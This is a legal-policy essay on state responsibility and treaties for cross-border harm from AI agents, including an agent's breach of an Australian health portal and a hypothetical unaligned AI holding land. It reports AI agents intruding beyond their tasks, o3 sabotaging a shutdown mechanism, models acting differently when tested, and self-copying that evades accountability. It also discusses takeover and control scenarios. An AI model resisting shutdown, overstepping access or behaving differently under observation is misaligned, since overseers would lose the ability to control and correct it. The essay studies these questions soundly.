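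As with the smelter, the company is private, so its conduct is not attributed to state A. State A is responsible only for failing to regulate it. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* reaches the same conclusion about AI agents in general.

If state A's army had run the agent, state A could not easily blame the software. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An agent is a tool and not an organ, but it would be odd if a state were responsible when an officer disobeyed orders but not when a program the officer had started went against its instructions.

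EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026) considers whether a state can violate another's sovereignty unintentionally, in a related case where its defensive AI system mounts an operation abroad without its operators' knowledge. The answer would not help state B against a private company's agent, because the duty to respect sovereignty binds states, not companies.

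Australia directed its complaints at OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government set up a taskforce to investigate whether the breach broke Australian law. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. At Trail, the tribes downstream also pursued the company instead of the Canadian government.

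### Whether state A could have foreseen it

*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024), the fullest treatment of due diligence for AI, distinguishes two customary duties that lawyers often merge. One comes from the Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, and the other is the no-harm principle.

| | Corfu Channel duty | No-harm principle |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must prevent | Acts contrary to another state's rights | Significant harm, even from lawful activities |
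| What the state must know | That the act is coming from its territory, or enough that it should have known | Nothing in particular, if science shows a risk |
| How bad the harm must be | No set threshold | More than detectable |

Coco and Dias argue that AI systems are known to fail in situations they were not trained for, so a government that allows their use in such situations should expect harm. An article in Just Security expresses more doubt, noting that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while an AI agent's actions may be unpredictable.

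The disagreement largely disappears if foreseeability applies to the type of accident instead of its details. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would attack this hospital software, just as nobody can predict which tanker will sink. But the type of accident was well documented by late 2026, so a government could hardly claim surprise that December, though it might have in the spring. EJIL: Talk! lists the German website, a July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), and four incidents involving models made by Anthropic.

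Whether harm is likely enough to meet the International Law Commission's definition of risk can depend on whether "the activity" means one run of an AI agent or the whole programme of runs. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a serious break-in abroad. A single run would then probably be too unlikely to cause harm to meet the definition. But a company that makes 5 billion runs a year should expect five such break-ins, and the chance of at least one is over 99 percent. The Commission's own examples, such as a reservoir, support treating the whole programme as the activity.

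### Whether the harm counts

Deaths and cancelled operations in 40 hospitals would easily count as significant harm, but the Medicare break-in probably would not. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor" because the agent had obtained only aggregated statistics, not patient data. The limited harm does not settle whether the United States met its duty, since the duty also depends on the risk, and an agent that can run commands on a government's server might have done far more damage.

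The requirement of physical consequences is a bigger obstacle. The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical effects, and their drafters were thinking of things like gas, water and radiation. In the hospital case, computer code leads to patients' deaths, which a court could reasonably treat as physical harm. It would be much harder to apply the articles to stolen data or a flood of false news.

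Coco and Dias would also include some of those cases. They quote the former rapporteur Quentin-Baxter, who wrote in 1983 that there was never an intention to limit the subject to ecological questions. They also cite UN surveys that mention claims for lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of moving people. This support is thin, because the lost-revenue example comes from one judge's separate opinion in a dispute over a seabed boundary, and anxiety about nuclear damage arises from a physical danger.

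States have sometimes used treaties to extend the duty to signals. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union requires members to stop electrical equipment from disrupting telecommunications in other member states. A 1936 convention required its parties to prevent broadcasts that incited war. Coco and Dias treat both as versions of the no-harm principle, but a sceptic could say that states wrote these rules into treaties because customary law did not already cover such harm.

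### Proving the connection

State B would have to prove that the agent caused the failure, that the failure caused the losses, and that better regulation in state A would have prevented them.

The records that identify the agent would be on the company's computers in state A. Australian officials learned of the June break-in from OpenAI's email, nearly three months later. The Corfu Channel judgment helps the injured state somewhat, because the ICJ held that a state may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when another state has exclusive control of the place where the evidence is. But state A could reply that it has no control over a private company's logs.

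Linking deaths to a computer failure is also harder than it seems. In 2020, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) shut down systems at a hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a woman to another city. She died, but German prosecutors dropped a homicide investigation because they could not show that the delay had killed her. A 2017 attack called WannaCry disrupted dozens of British hospital trusts and led to thousands of cancelled appointments, but a later study found no significant rise in deaths. State B would find it easier to prove what it spent on overtime and new computer systems. Most of the compensation Costa Rica recovered from Nicaragua was likewise for its expenses.

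OpenAI has given some evidence on whether regulation would have helped. Smalley and Greig report that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company cut its research agents off from the live internet and gave them stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. The company was assessing its own controls, but a source state would find it awkward to call such measures impossible or too expensive when a company adopted them within weeks.

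State A would also point to the flaw in the hospitals' software. Under the articles on state responsibility, a court considers an injured party's own negligence when it decides on reparation, so state B might recover only part of its loss.

### What a careful government would have done

Under the 2001 articles, state A should have required companies to get permission before running agents of this kind, and should have required an assessment of the harm the agents might do abroad. Coco and Dias propose impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. Just Security adds limits on what an agent can do and systems for detecting failures. In the hospital case, a rule against giving experimental agents live internet access would probably have been enough.

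Prior notification does not transfer well to AI. The owner of a smelter can tell which country is downwind, but an AI agent with internet access can reach almost every country. A state cannot send technical files to nearly 200 governments and wait six months for their replies each time a company starts an experiment. A published safety assessment might work instead.

The duty to notify after an accident fits much better. The articles require a source state to warn, without delay, the states likely to be harmed, and a treaty has required the same for nuclear accidents since Chernobyl. But a government can't warn others about an incident it hasn't heard of, so State A would first need a law that makes companies report break-ins quickly, perhaps within three days. OpenAI took about a month to tell Services Australia after recording the incident, and later said this was because it wanted to give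 a full account. Australia is considering mandatory reporting in AI laws due from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026).

*The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) argues that a duty to monitor networks is the most important step in preventing cyber harm across borders, but acknowledges that it raises problems of privacy and state capacity. Those problems should be smaller for AI agents. A government could require a company to monitor its own agents, which would not involve reading private citizens' internet traffic. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing its own records, so it already had the necessary information.

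### Governments that reject a general duty

In a 2023 statement on international law, Costa Rica accepted a binding duty to prevent significant harm through computer networks. Its government had declared a national emergency in May 2022 after a wave of ransomware attacks. Another attack at the end of that month forced the agency that runs its public hospitals to reschedule more than 30,000 appointments. Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands also describe due diligence as an obligation in this field.

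Israel, Canada and Britain still call the duty voluntary in cyberspace, according to Okwori. Britain said in 2021 that states had chosen to describe it as a non-binding norm, so there was not enough practice to prove a customary rule. Experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, had agreed on the norm at the UN in 2015 as part of a larger set. Under it, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. Read literally, the norm would not cover the hospital case, because a private company's accident is not an internationally wrongful act.

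Some lawyers doubt that any general duty of diligence exists, in cyberspace or elsewhere. Neil McDonald argued in a 2019 article that due diligence is a standard within particular rules, such as those on embassies or rivers, and creates no obligation where no such rule applies. The ICJ was similarly cautious in its 2007 ruling on the duty to prevent genocide, saying that it was not setting out general law for every obligation to prevent something. A duty that covered every kind of harm could also give an authoritarian government a legal argument for demanding that its neighbours silence its critics.

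Coco and Dias partly agree. They describe due diligence as a standard found across a patchwork of duties, but count the no-harm principle among those that apply in every field. They argue that international law is technology-neutral, so an established rule covers new technologies without separate state practice for each one. The ICJ's approach to climate change partly supports them. In 2025, the court extended the duty from local smoke to greenhouse gases without first looking for state practice on that specific problem. But greenhouse gases are still physical pollution, unlike a computer intrusion.

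State B could avoid much of this dispute in its claim over the hospitals by relying on the existing no-harm principle and emphasising the deaths, without asking a court to recognise a duty that covers all digital harm. The objections of Israel, Canada and Britain would still weaken its case, though they matter most for harms with no physical effects.

### Precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) instead derives a duty to regulate AI from precaution combined with the right to life in human rights law. The paper addresses human extinction, for which there is no record of past accidents and no scientific consensus on the probability. It argues that precaution is a general principle of international law, so this uncertainty does not excuse states from regulating AI before anyone can prove the danger.

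A claim based on the right to life does not require harm to cross a border, because a government owes the duty to people rather than to a neighbouring state. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that states must also regulate companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. But the committee's interpretations are not binding, and the argument is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries where it matters most. The United States has long denied that the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, applies outside its territory, and China signed the treaty in 1998 but never ratified it.

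The claim about precaution also goes further than the courts, which have not settled whether precaution is a binding rule in its own right. Even so, Druzin and colleagues address a real gap. Ordinary prevention relies on governments learning from earlier harm, which works well enough for break-ins by a malfunctioning agent but is impossible for extinction.

### Funds for AI harm

If state A had been careful, the hospitals could recover damages only from the company. Liability for autonomous AI is largely untested even within one country. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that after the July break-in, the head of Hugging Face said there should be a way to hold companies accountable, but that his company would not sue for now.

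Tran looks for ideas in compensation schemes for nuclear accidents, environmental damage and vaccine injuries. The ideas include strict liability, funds that share the cost across an industry, and a rule that channels all claims to one party. Because rivalry between states makes agreement on binding liability unlikely, Tran asks which kinds of harm a scheme could handle rather than designing a fund.

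The hospital failure is the easiest kind in Tran's classification because the victims are identifiable, their losses are fairly easy to count, and the response takes days or weeks. Insurers have begun to pilot policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. The hardest kinds are slow, widespread harms that nobody can trace to one event, and sudden catastrophes too large for private insurers. Governments would have to cover part of the losses from a catastrophe, but Tran questions whether the public should underwrite a private technology whose benefits are less clearly shared than those of vaccines.

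Channelling liability to one party is simple when a single company runs a reactor or owns a tanker. An AI accident may involve a developer, a company that adapted the model, a cloud provider and a user, each in a different country. A treaty could still make one of them liable, as the oil pollution treaties do with the shipowner, and let the parties divide the cost among themselves by contract.

The levy and the insurance requirement are harder to copy. The oil fund charges importers by the tonne, which is roughly related to the risk of a spill. A fund for AI could charge by computing power or revenue, but a small company running a careless experiment might do more harm than a large one with a billion ordinary users. Ports turn away uninsured tankers, and a government could similarly bar uninsured companies from selling AI services in its market. But the agent that broke into Medicare's portal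 was an internal research system that OpenAI never offered to Australians.

### Limits on computing power

Customary international law leaves states to argue about what was reasonable. A treaty could set numerical limits, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding treaty on AI risks, sets no such limits. They note that its drafters deliberately kept its principles general.

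Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone if it were built with current methods. An annotated draft treaty published with the book would ban using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI model. It would also require supervision of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were introduced in 2022.

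If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ calculations, while a thousand could do it in a month. A group of chips small enough to escape supervision could therefore break the training limit only very slowly.

A limit like this shares the ozone treaty's main advantage, since nobody has to prove harm or carelessness. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so governments could count them at the source, much as they counted CFCs at a few dozen factories. But violations would be easier to hide than with CFCs, because sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers and an illegal training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere for a distant station to measure.

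Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same limit on computing power would allow eight times as much effective training after two years. The draft therefore restricts research into better methods too, but that restriction is far harder to verify than the number of chips. And a limit on training would not protect the hospitals from a model that already exists.

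By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as much computing to train as the draft would allow. A limit so far below what companies already do would require a much larger sacrifice from the United States and China than the test ban of 1963 required from the superpowers. If their governments came to share the view of the danger behind the draft, however, each would have its own reason to stop, as the United States had with CFCs.

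Statements by the American and Chinese governments in 2025 did not point towards such a treaty. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation two months earlier, but its plan set no limit on computing power. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree on a narrower point in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either side to give up anything it wanted, and it included no way to check compliance.

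### Threatened sabotage

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats of sabotage. They argued that if one state tried to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

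The idea requires no court and no trust, and the test ban shows that rivals can restrain each other without a forum. But the superpowers could detect each other's tests from a distance, while a decisive advance in AI might be a better training method that no satellite can see. States would also have to agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance. A government that mistook ordinary commercial research for such a bid might attack, and one that expected an attack might hide or disperse its data centres, which would make mistakes more likely.

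Sabotage of this kind would also be hard to justify legally. A countermeasure must respond to a breach that has already occurred, and it cannot involve force. Unless state A's project had already breached an obligation, a rival that damaged its data centre would probably be breaking international law.

Threats meant to deter a bid for dominance would do little for the hospitals in state B, since no one was seeking dominance. Carrying out those threats could even add to the problem, because sabotage can spread beyond its target. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against companies in Ukraine. It spread around the world within hours, disabled a hospital network in Pennsylvania, and did about $10 billion of damage by the US government's estimate.

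## AI systems as holders outside any shared legal order

In the hospital case, a company ran the AI agent and a government could regulate the company. Suppose instead that an AI system controlled its own land, power stations and factories and took orders from no company or state. No such system exists. The scenario comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

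### A share of influence and what can damage it

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which people control 99 percent of all resources and an unaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from theirs, controls 1 percent. He asked whether people could expect to keep about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. They could if, for every strategy the AI system might use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. For example, if the AI system built solar farms and robot factories, people could have their own aligned AI systems do the same on 99 times the scale.

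The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then copy the second player's method. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. The proof works only for games where an extra move can never hurt the player who makes it.

In replies to Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested several ways the post's assumption might fail. One was that an unaligned AI system pursues a fixed goal, while a person's AI system has to serve someone who does not yet know what they want. Dai also argued that an AI system which respects its user's mistakes will lose ground to one that exploits them. Christiano replied that a good AI system would follow what its user would want after reflection, including the wish to stay in control and gather resources for later. He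 conceded that people who care little about the distant future might give unaligned systems a one-time advantage. Dai thought even this could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a later blog post, starts from the point that humanity now has all the power. To lose it, people would have to give some of it up irreversibly, and since they presumably don't want to, they would have to make a mistake. The argument is plausible for humanity as a whole, because someone has to build the unaligned system, but less plausible for each holder separately. For example, smoke damaged the crops of the farmers below Trail even though they had made no mistake and given nothing away.

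Spillovers raise a problem that copying does not solve. Suppose the AI system with 1 percent of resources releases an engineered pathogen, by accident or because containment was not worth the effort to it. People with 99 percent of resources could make a pathogen too, but it would not infect the AI system. Holding a large share of the world's resources therefore gives an owner little protection if a neighbour can make those resources useless to them.

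### The conditions one by one

In this example, the AI system holds desert land next to a human state. It runs solar farms, a chip factory and a biology laboratory, and cares about people only as far as they affect its goals. Solvents from the factory could seep into groundwater that crosses the border, and microbes could escape from the laboratory. Its software agents also use the same internet as everyone else. The table compares the system's position with that of the states in the earlier cases.

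| Condition | What supplied it between states | Would the AI holder have it? | What follows if not | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Recognised states, which keep their duties when governments change | Doubtful, since it could copy, split or retrain itself | Nobody knows whom to hold to a promise | Evidence on present AI agents |
| Known boundary | Mapped borders | Yes for land, no for software on rented computers | Nobody can tell what has left the holding | Evidence for software, conjecture for land |
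| Measurable flow | Smoke recorders, air stations, river gauges | Yes for solvents, often no for code or microbes | Cheating stays hidden until it does harm | Evidence from recent break-ins, conjecture for microbes |
| Facts both sides accept | Shared monitoring and jointly appointed scientists | Perhaps only for simple measurements | The two sides cannot agree that a breach occurred | Conjecture |
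| Mutual vulnerability | Shared air and water, and similar bodies | Partly, since it needs chips and power but not food | Restraint helps only the human side | Evidence on what computers need, conjecture on the rest |
| Something to withhold | Trade, money and water | Probably at first, perhaps not later | The affected state has no penalty to impose | Conjecture |
| Repeated dealing | Neighbours that expected to remain neighbours | Only while it expects to go on needing people | A breach has no later cost | Conjecture |
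| Harm that can be repaired | Lost crops and damaged land, which money could cover | Yes for a poisoned well, no for a pandemic that kills most people | Compensation comes too late | The nature of the harm |
| A forum | Joint commissions, and courts that both states accepted | Not now, because no international court would accept an AI system as a party | Talks or force decide every dispute | Present law |

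Some of these answers depend more on the kind of spillover than on the holder. The human state could drill wells on its own side of the border and test the water for solvents, whoever owned the factory. It would have far more trouble tracing a software agent. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI reported it, and an AI holder might not report one.

The two sides could find it difficult to agree on the facts if the AI system were much better at science than any person. It could produce a study of the groundwater that human experts could neither fault nor confirm. This problem did not arise at Trail, where neither side's scientists were far ahead of the other's. The two sides might still agree on a limit that a cheap instrument can check, such as a concentration of solvent in a well. A limit that depended on a complex model would be harder to agree on, because people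 would have to trust the AI system's calculations.

Three conditions present the most serious difficulties: lasting identity, mutual vulnerability and harm that can be repaired.

### Who made the promise

States seldom disappear, and when they do, a successor usually takes over at least some of their obligations, but an AI system could divide or replace itself in minutes.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in AI agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection.

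The article distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an AI agent's act to a responsible person or company, which is all a court would need in the hospital case. Thick identity picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. An AI holder with no responsible person or company can have only thick identity.

A penalty does not deter wrongdoing if it falls on the wrong entity. Arbel and colleagues compare AI agents to twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets her way, Anna can confess to everything while Betty keeps the money. The desert AI system could similarly sign an agreement on solvents and then transfer the factory to a copy, leaving the signatory with no assets.

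Present AI systems already show several of the difficulties. Agents work in swarms that sometimes include models from different companies. A developer can change a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its instructions without changing its name. Researchers cannot read a system's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from what it does.

Shutdown experiments also offer some evidence on whether models treat copies as themselves. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest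 to their copies. The evidence is weak, because small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons. But if wording can change what a system treats as itself, a neighbouring state could hardly be sure what the system's promise covers.

### Harm that only one side feels

Soviet fallout also fell on Soviet children, so the Soviet government had its own reason to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The desert AI system would have no such reason to contain a human disease or keep solvents out of drinking water.

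An AI system might care about a few spillovers because they could harm it. Sulphurous gases corrode the copper and silver in circuit boards, so smoke like that from the Trail smelter could damage a data centre, although filtering the incoming air would probably be easier than negotiating a treaty. Malicious software is a better reason for a treaty, because it could spread between human networks and the AI system's computers and damage both. A ban on releasing it would resemble the nuclear test ban. This is conjecture, since nobody knows how well such a system could protect itself.

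People could also make themselves dangerous to the AI system. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests a mechanism that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This might severely harm an AI system but be only a modest setback for people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. A shutdown system that worked only some of the time would also increase the AI system's expected losses from attacking people.

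Such threats might deter a war, but they are a poor way to limit pollution. Fallout harmed the country that produced it even if no one retaliated. A state that threatened to wreck chip factories over contaminated wells would have to be ready to start a much larger conflict, and the AI system could reasonably doubt that the state was ready. Pakistan's threat of war over the Indus has the same weakness.

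Canada and the United States each had reason to want a general rule against cross-border harm, because either could be the next victim. The AI system would have little reason to want one, because it would expect to be the source of the harm in nearly every dispute about water, air or disease.

### Damage nobody can repair

Reparation comes after the harm, which is sometimes too late. The AI system could pay for clean water if solvents poisoned a well, but no payment could repair the harm if a pathogen from its laboratory killed most people.

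The same problem limits agreements. Salib and Goldstein point out that people and AI systems could not credibly sign a contract not to destroy each other, because no one would be left to sue over a breach. Repeated dealing would not help either, because a party that had been destroyed could not punish the breach later.

All the protection would therefore have to come before the accident, which makes inspection essential. A human state would need the kind of access to the laboratory that investigators had to the Trail smelter, and experts who could recognise a dangerous experiment. Salib and Goldstein oppose comprehensive privacy rights for AI systems, because secrecy would let them develop new capabilities unseen and make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength. But a holder outside any legal order could keep inspectors out even without a right to privacy.

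People would also have to act without knowing how much risk was too much. The Trail tribunal ran a trial period with smoke, but nobody could safely do that with an escaped pathogen. Under this kind of uncertainty, Barrett and Dannenberg's students failed to prevent a loss that all of them would share, whereas here the AI system might lose nothing.

### States also lack an enforcer

One reply is that these comparisons set too high a standard for an AI holder, since international law has no enforcer either and the test ban has still lasted.

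This argument is right about enforcement. It might still be possible to restrain the desert AI system even if nobody could arrest it. But the test ban also depended on mutual exposure and easy detection, which might be missing in this case.

Realists in international relations hold that states obey international law only when they wish to. If the same is true of people and AI systems, changing the law would do little to change how they treat each other. Salib and Goldstein answer that these dealings would not begin in anarchy, because AI companies, police and judges all work within domestic law. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI system's contract while the law treats the system as property, however sensible enforcement might be. Salib and Goldstein also think that law can help opponents coordinate by showing each what the other intends.

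Their answer works best while AI systems still operate inside states. A system that held its own territory would have much less reason to care what a judge thought. People who want AI systems to share a legal order with them will probably have to build it before any system can do without it. Each of the following three proposals could supply part of that order.

### AI systems built to obey treaties

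Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose in *Treaty-Following AI* that a state could build its AI agents to refuse orders that would break a treaty. The idea extends earlier work on AI agents that obey domestic law, a field that *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) surveys.

Suppose a treaty between two states bans the release of engineered microbes that could cross their border, and an official tells an AI agent to schedule an outdoor trial. The agent looks for provisions the trial might breach and interprets them. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules or the decisions of an arbitration body. It then estimates the chance that the trial would breach the treaty and compares this with the legal risk the treaty allows. If the treaty allowed a 1 percent risk and the agent's estimate was 3 percent, the agent would refuse and could suggest an indoor trial.

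One weakness of the no-harm principle is that a government can promise restraint and then let an official or a company ignore the promise. AI agents that would not carry out the forbidden act could address this. Other states would then have less need to watch everything the government did, although they would still need to verify that it was using the agents it had declared.

Evidence on present systems is mixed. In 2025, AI-written briefs entered anonymously in the Jessup competition, a mock international court for law students, received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect. But the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could describe the correct method for identifying a customary rule without using that method to reach their answers. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected that they were being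 tested. A government could therefore receive a convincing legal explanation from an AI agent that had decided on other grounds.

A capable agent might also try to evade a treaty by arguing that it binds only states and that the agent is not a state. To prevent this, the proposal would name the agents explicitly in the treaty and clarify when their acts count as those of the state that uses them. States would remain the parties, and the agents themselves would owe no duties under international law. This fits the existing no-harm principle well but does not make an independent AI system a member of the legal order.

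The proposal has an unusual advantage if one side becomes much stronger. An AI system that reliably obeyed a treaty because of how people had built it might keep to the limit even after nobody could punish it. But this assumes the alignment has worked. The desert AI system is unaligned by definition, and a treaty would not restrain it if it had never been built to obey the treaty or had learned only to appear to obey it.

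### Contracts, property and something to withhold

Salib and Goldstein try to give unaligned AI systems a reason for restraint. Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company would prefer to shut it down and replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The system could not achieve its goals after a shutdown, so it would have a reason to resist, and each side would then have a reason to attack first.

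They argue that a legal right not to be shut down would not remove the danger, because an AI system could not trust people to keep respecting it. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. Trade leaves both sides better off, so each would lose something by starting a conflict. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they note that corporations and nation-states already have such rights.

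For spillovers, the right to own property may matter most, because a court can order an owner to pay for a poisoned well and seize the owner's assets if it refuses. Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on a system improving its own capabilities without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how far a breach moved the system towards uncontrollable power, because the breach might not yet have harmed anyone.

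Trade alone would not guarantee peace. In the model, each side does best by co-operating if it expects the other to co-operate, but does better by attacking if it expects an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual co-operation is worth 10 to each side, mutual attack is worth 2 to each, and a surprise attack is worth 6 to the attacker and nothing to the victim. If a side believes the other will co-operate with probability *q*, co-operating is worth 10*q* and attacking is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*). It should co-operate if *q* is at least one-third.

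Legal rights might raise each side's confidence above that level. But if the AI system became strong enough that a surprise attack was worth more than 10 to it, no amount of confidence would make co-operation its better choice.

People and AI systems could keep trading long after the AI systems surpassed people at every task. Salib and Goldstein compare the AI system to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in 30 minutes. Doing them would lose her $500 of work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. An AI system short of computing power might likewise pay people to maintain its machines so that it could use every chip for something it valued more, and people could then withhold that labour.

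The argument depends on which resource the AI system lacks. People need energy to live, but not advanced chips. If energy were scarce, the system might prefer to do the maintenance itself and take the power that people were using. This is conjecture about an economy that does not exist, though the underlying principle of comparative advantage is well established.

Trade also protects trading partners better than bystanders. The desert AI system would have a reason to keep its technicians alive and their wells clean, but much less reason to protect a downstream village that sold it nothing, unless the technicians refused to work until the village had clean water too.

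The proposal is weakest when the AI system is much stronger than people, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. In their example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 percent from war, so both would prefer a deal that gave them more than that. If the AI system instead had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, it could expect about 98 percent from war. It would then accept only deals that left people with less than 2 percent, even if they had begun with Christiano's 99 percent. An AI system that could win without losses and needed nothing from people would have no reason to make a deal.

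Rights could help a system reach that point by letting it earn money and buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein think the risk is worth taking for systems of moderate power, which they expect would otherwise fight people. That conclusion depends heavily on their model. If people could control such systems another way, rights would look much more dangerous.

### A legal identity for AI systems

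Contracts and penalties require someone to hold responsible. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Each AI agent acting for it would need a digital certificate specifying what that agent may do, such as read email or spend up to $100. A public registry would let anyone check an agent's permissions.

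With an A-corp, no one has to decide which copies are the same AI system. If an agent uses its certificate to order a shipment of solvent, the A-corp is responsible, whichever copy placed the order. The article also predicts that the AI systems in charge would share control only with systems that shared their goals, because they would not want to lose the A-corp's money and computing power. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and the survivors would act more like single agents with stable aims.

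Human corporations give this some support, since they keep their debts when their staff change, and fines can affect their behaviour. But the prediction that AI systems would organise themselves the same way is conjecture. Corporations also hide assets in subsidiaries, and an AI system could probably do this faster.

The design keeps the AI system inside a human legal order because the design depends on human owners, courts and customers who check certificates. Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry that a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so. They argue that A-corps would make the system's wealth visible, so that courts could confiscate it, and would give the system a lawful way to pursue its goals. This could work well against an unaligned system that still needed banks and suppliers, but the desert AI system has its own power and factories, so it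 could let the certificate lapse.

Arbel and colleagues add that other A-corps would profit from trade and order, so they might act together against one that turned on people. A group of AI holders could perhaps restrain a member that no human state could control. They would have the most reason to do so when its spillovers threatened their own chips or networks, and much less when it poisoned only people. Holders can also keep order among themselves while excluding those they harm. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African government was represented.
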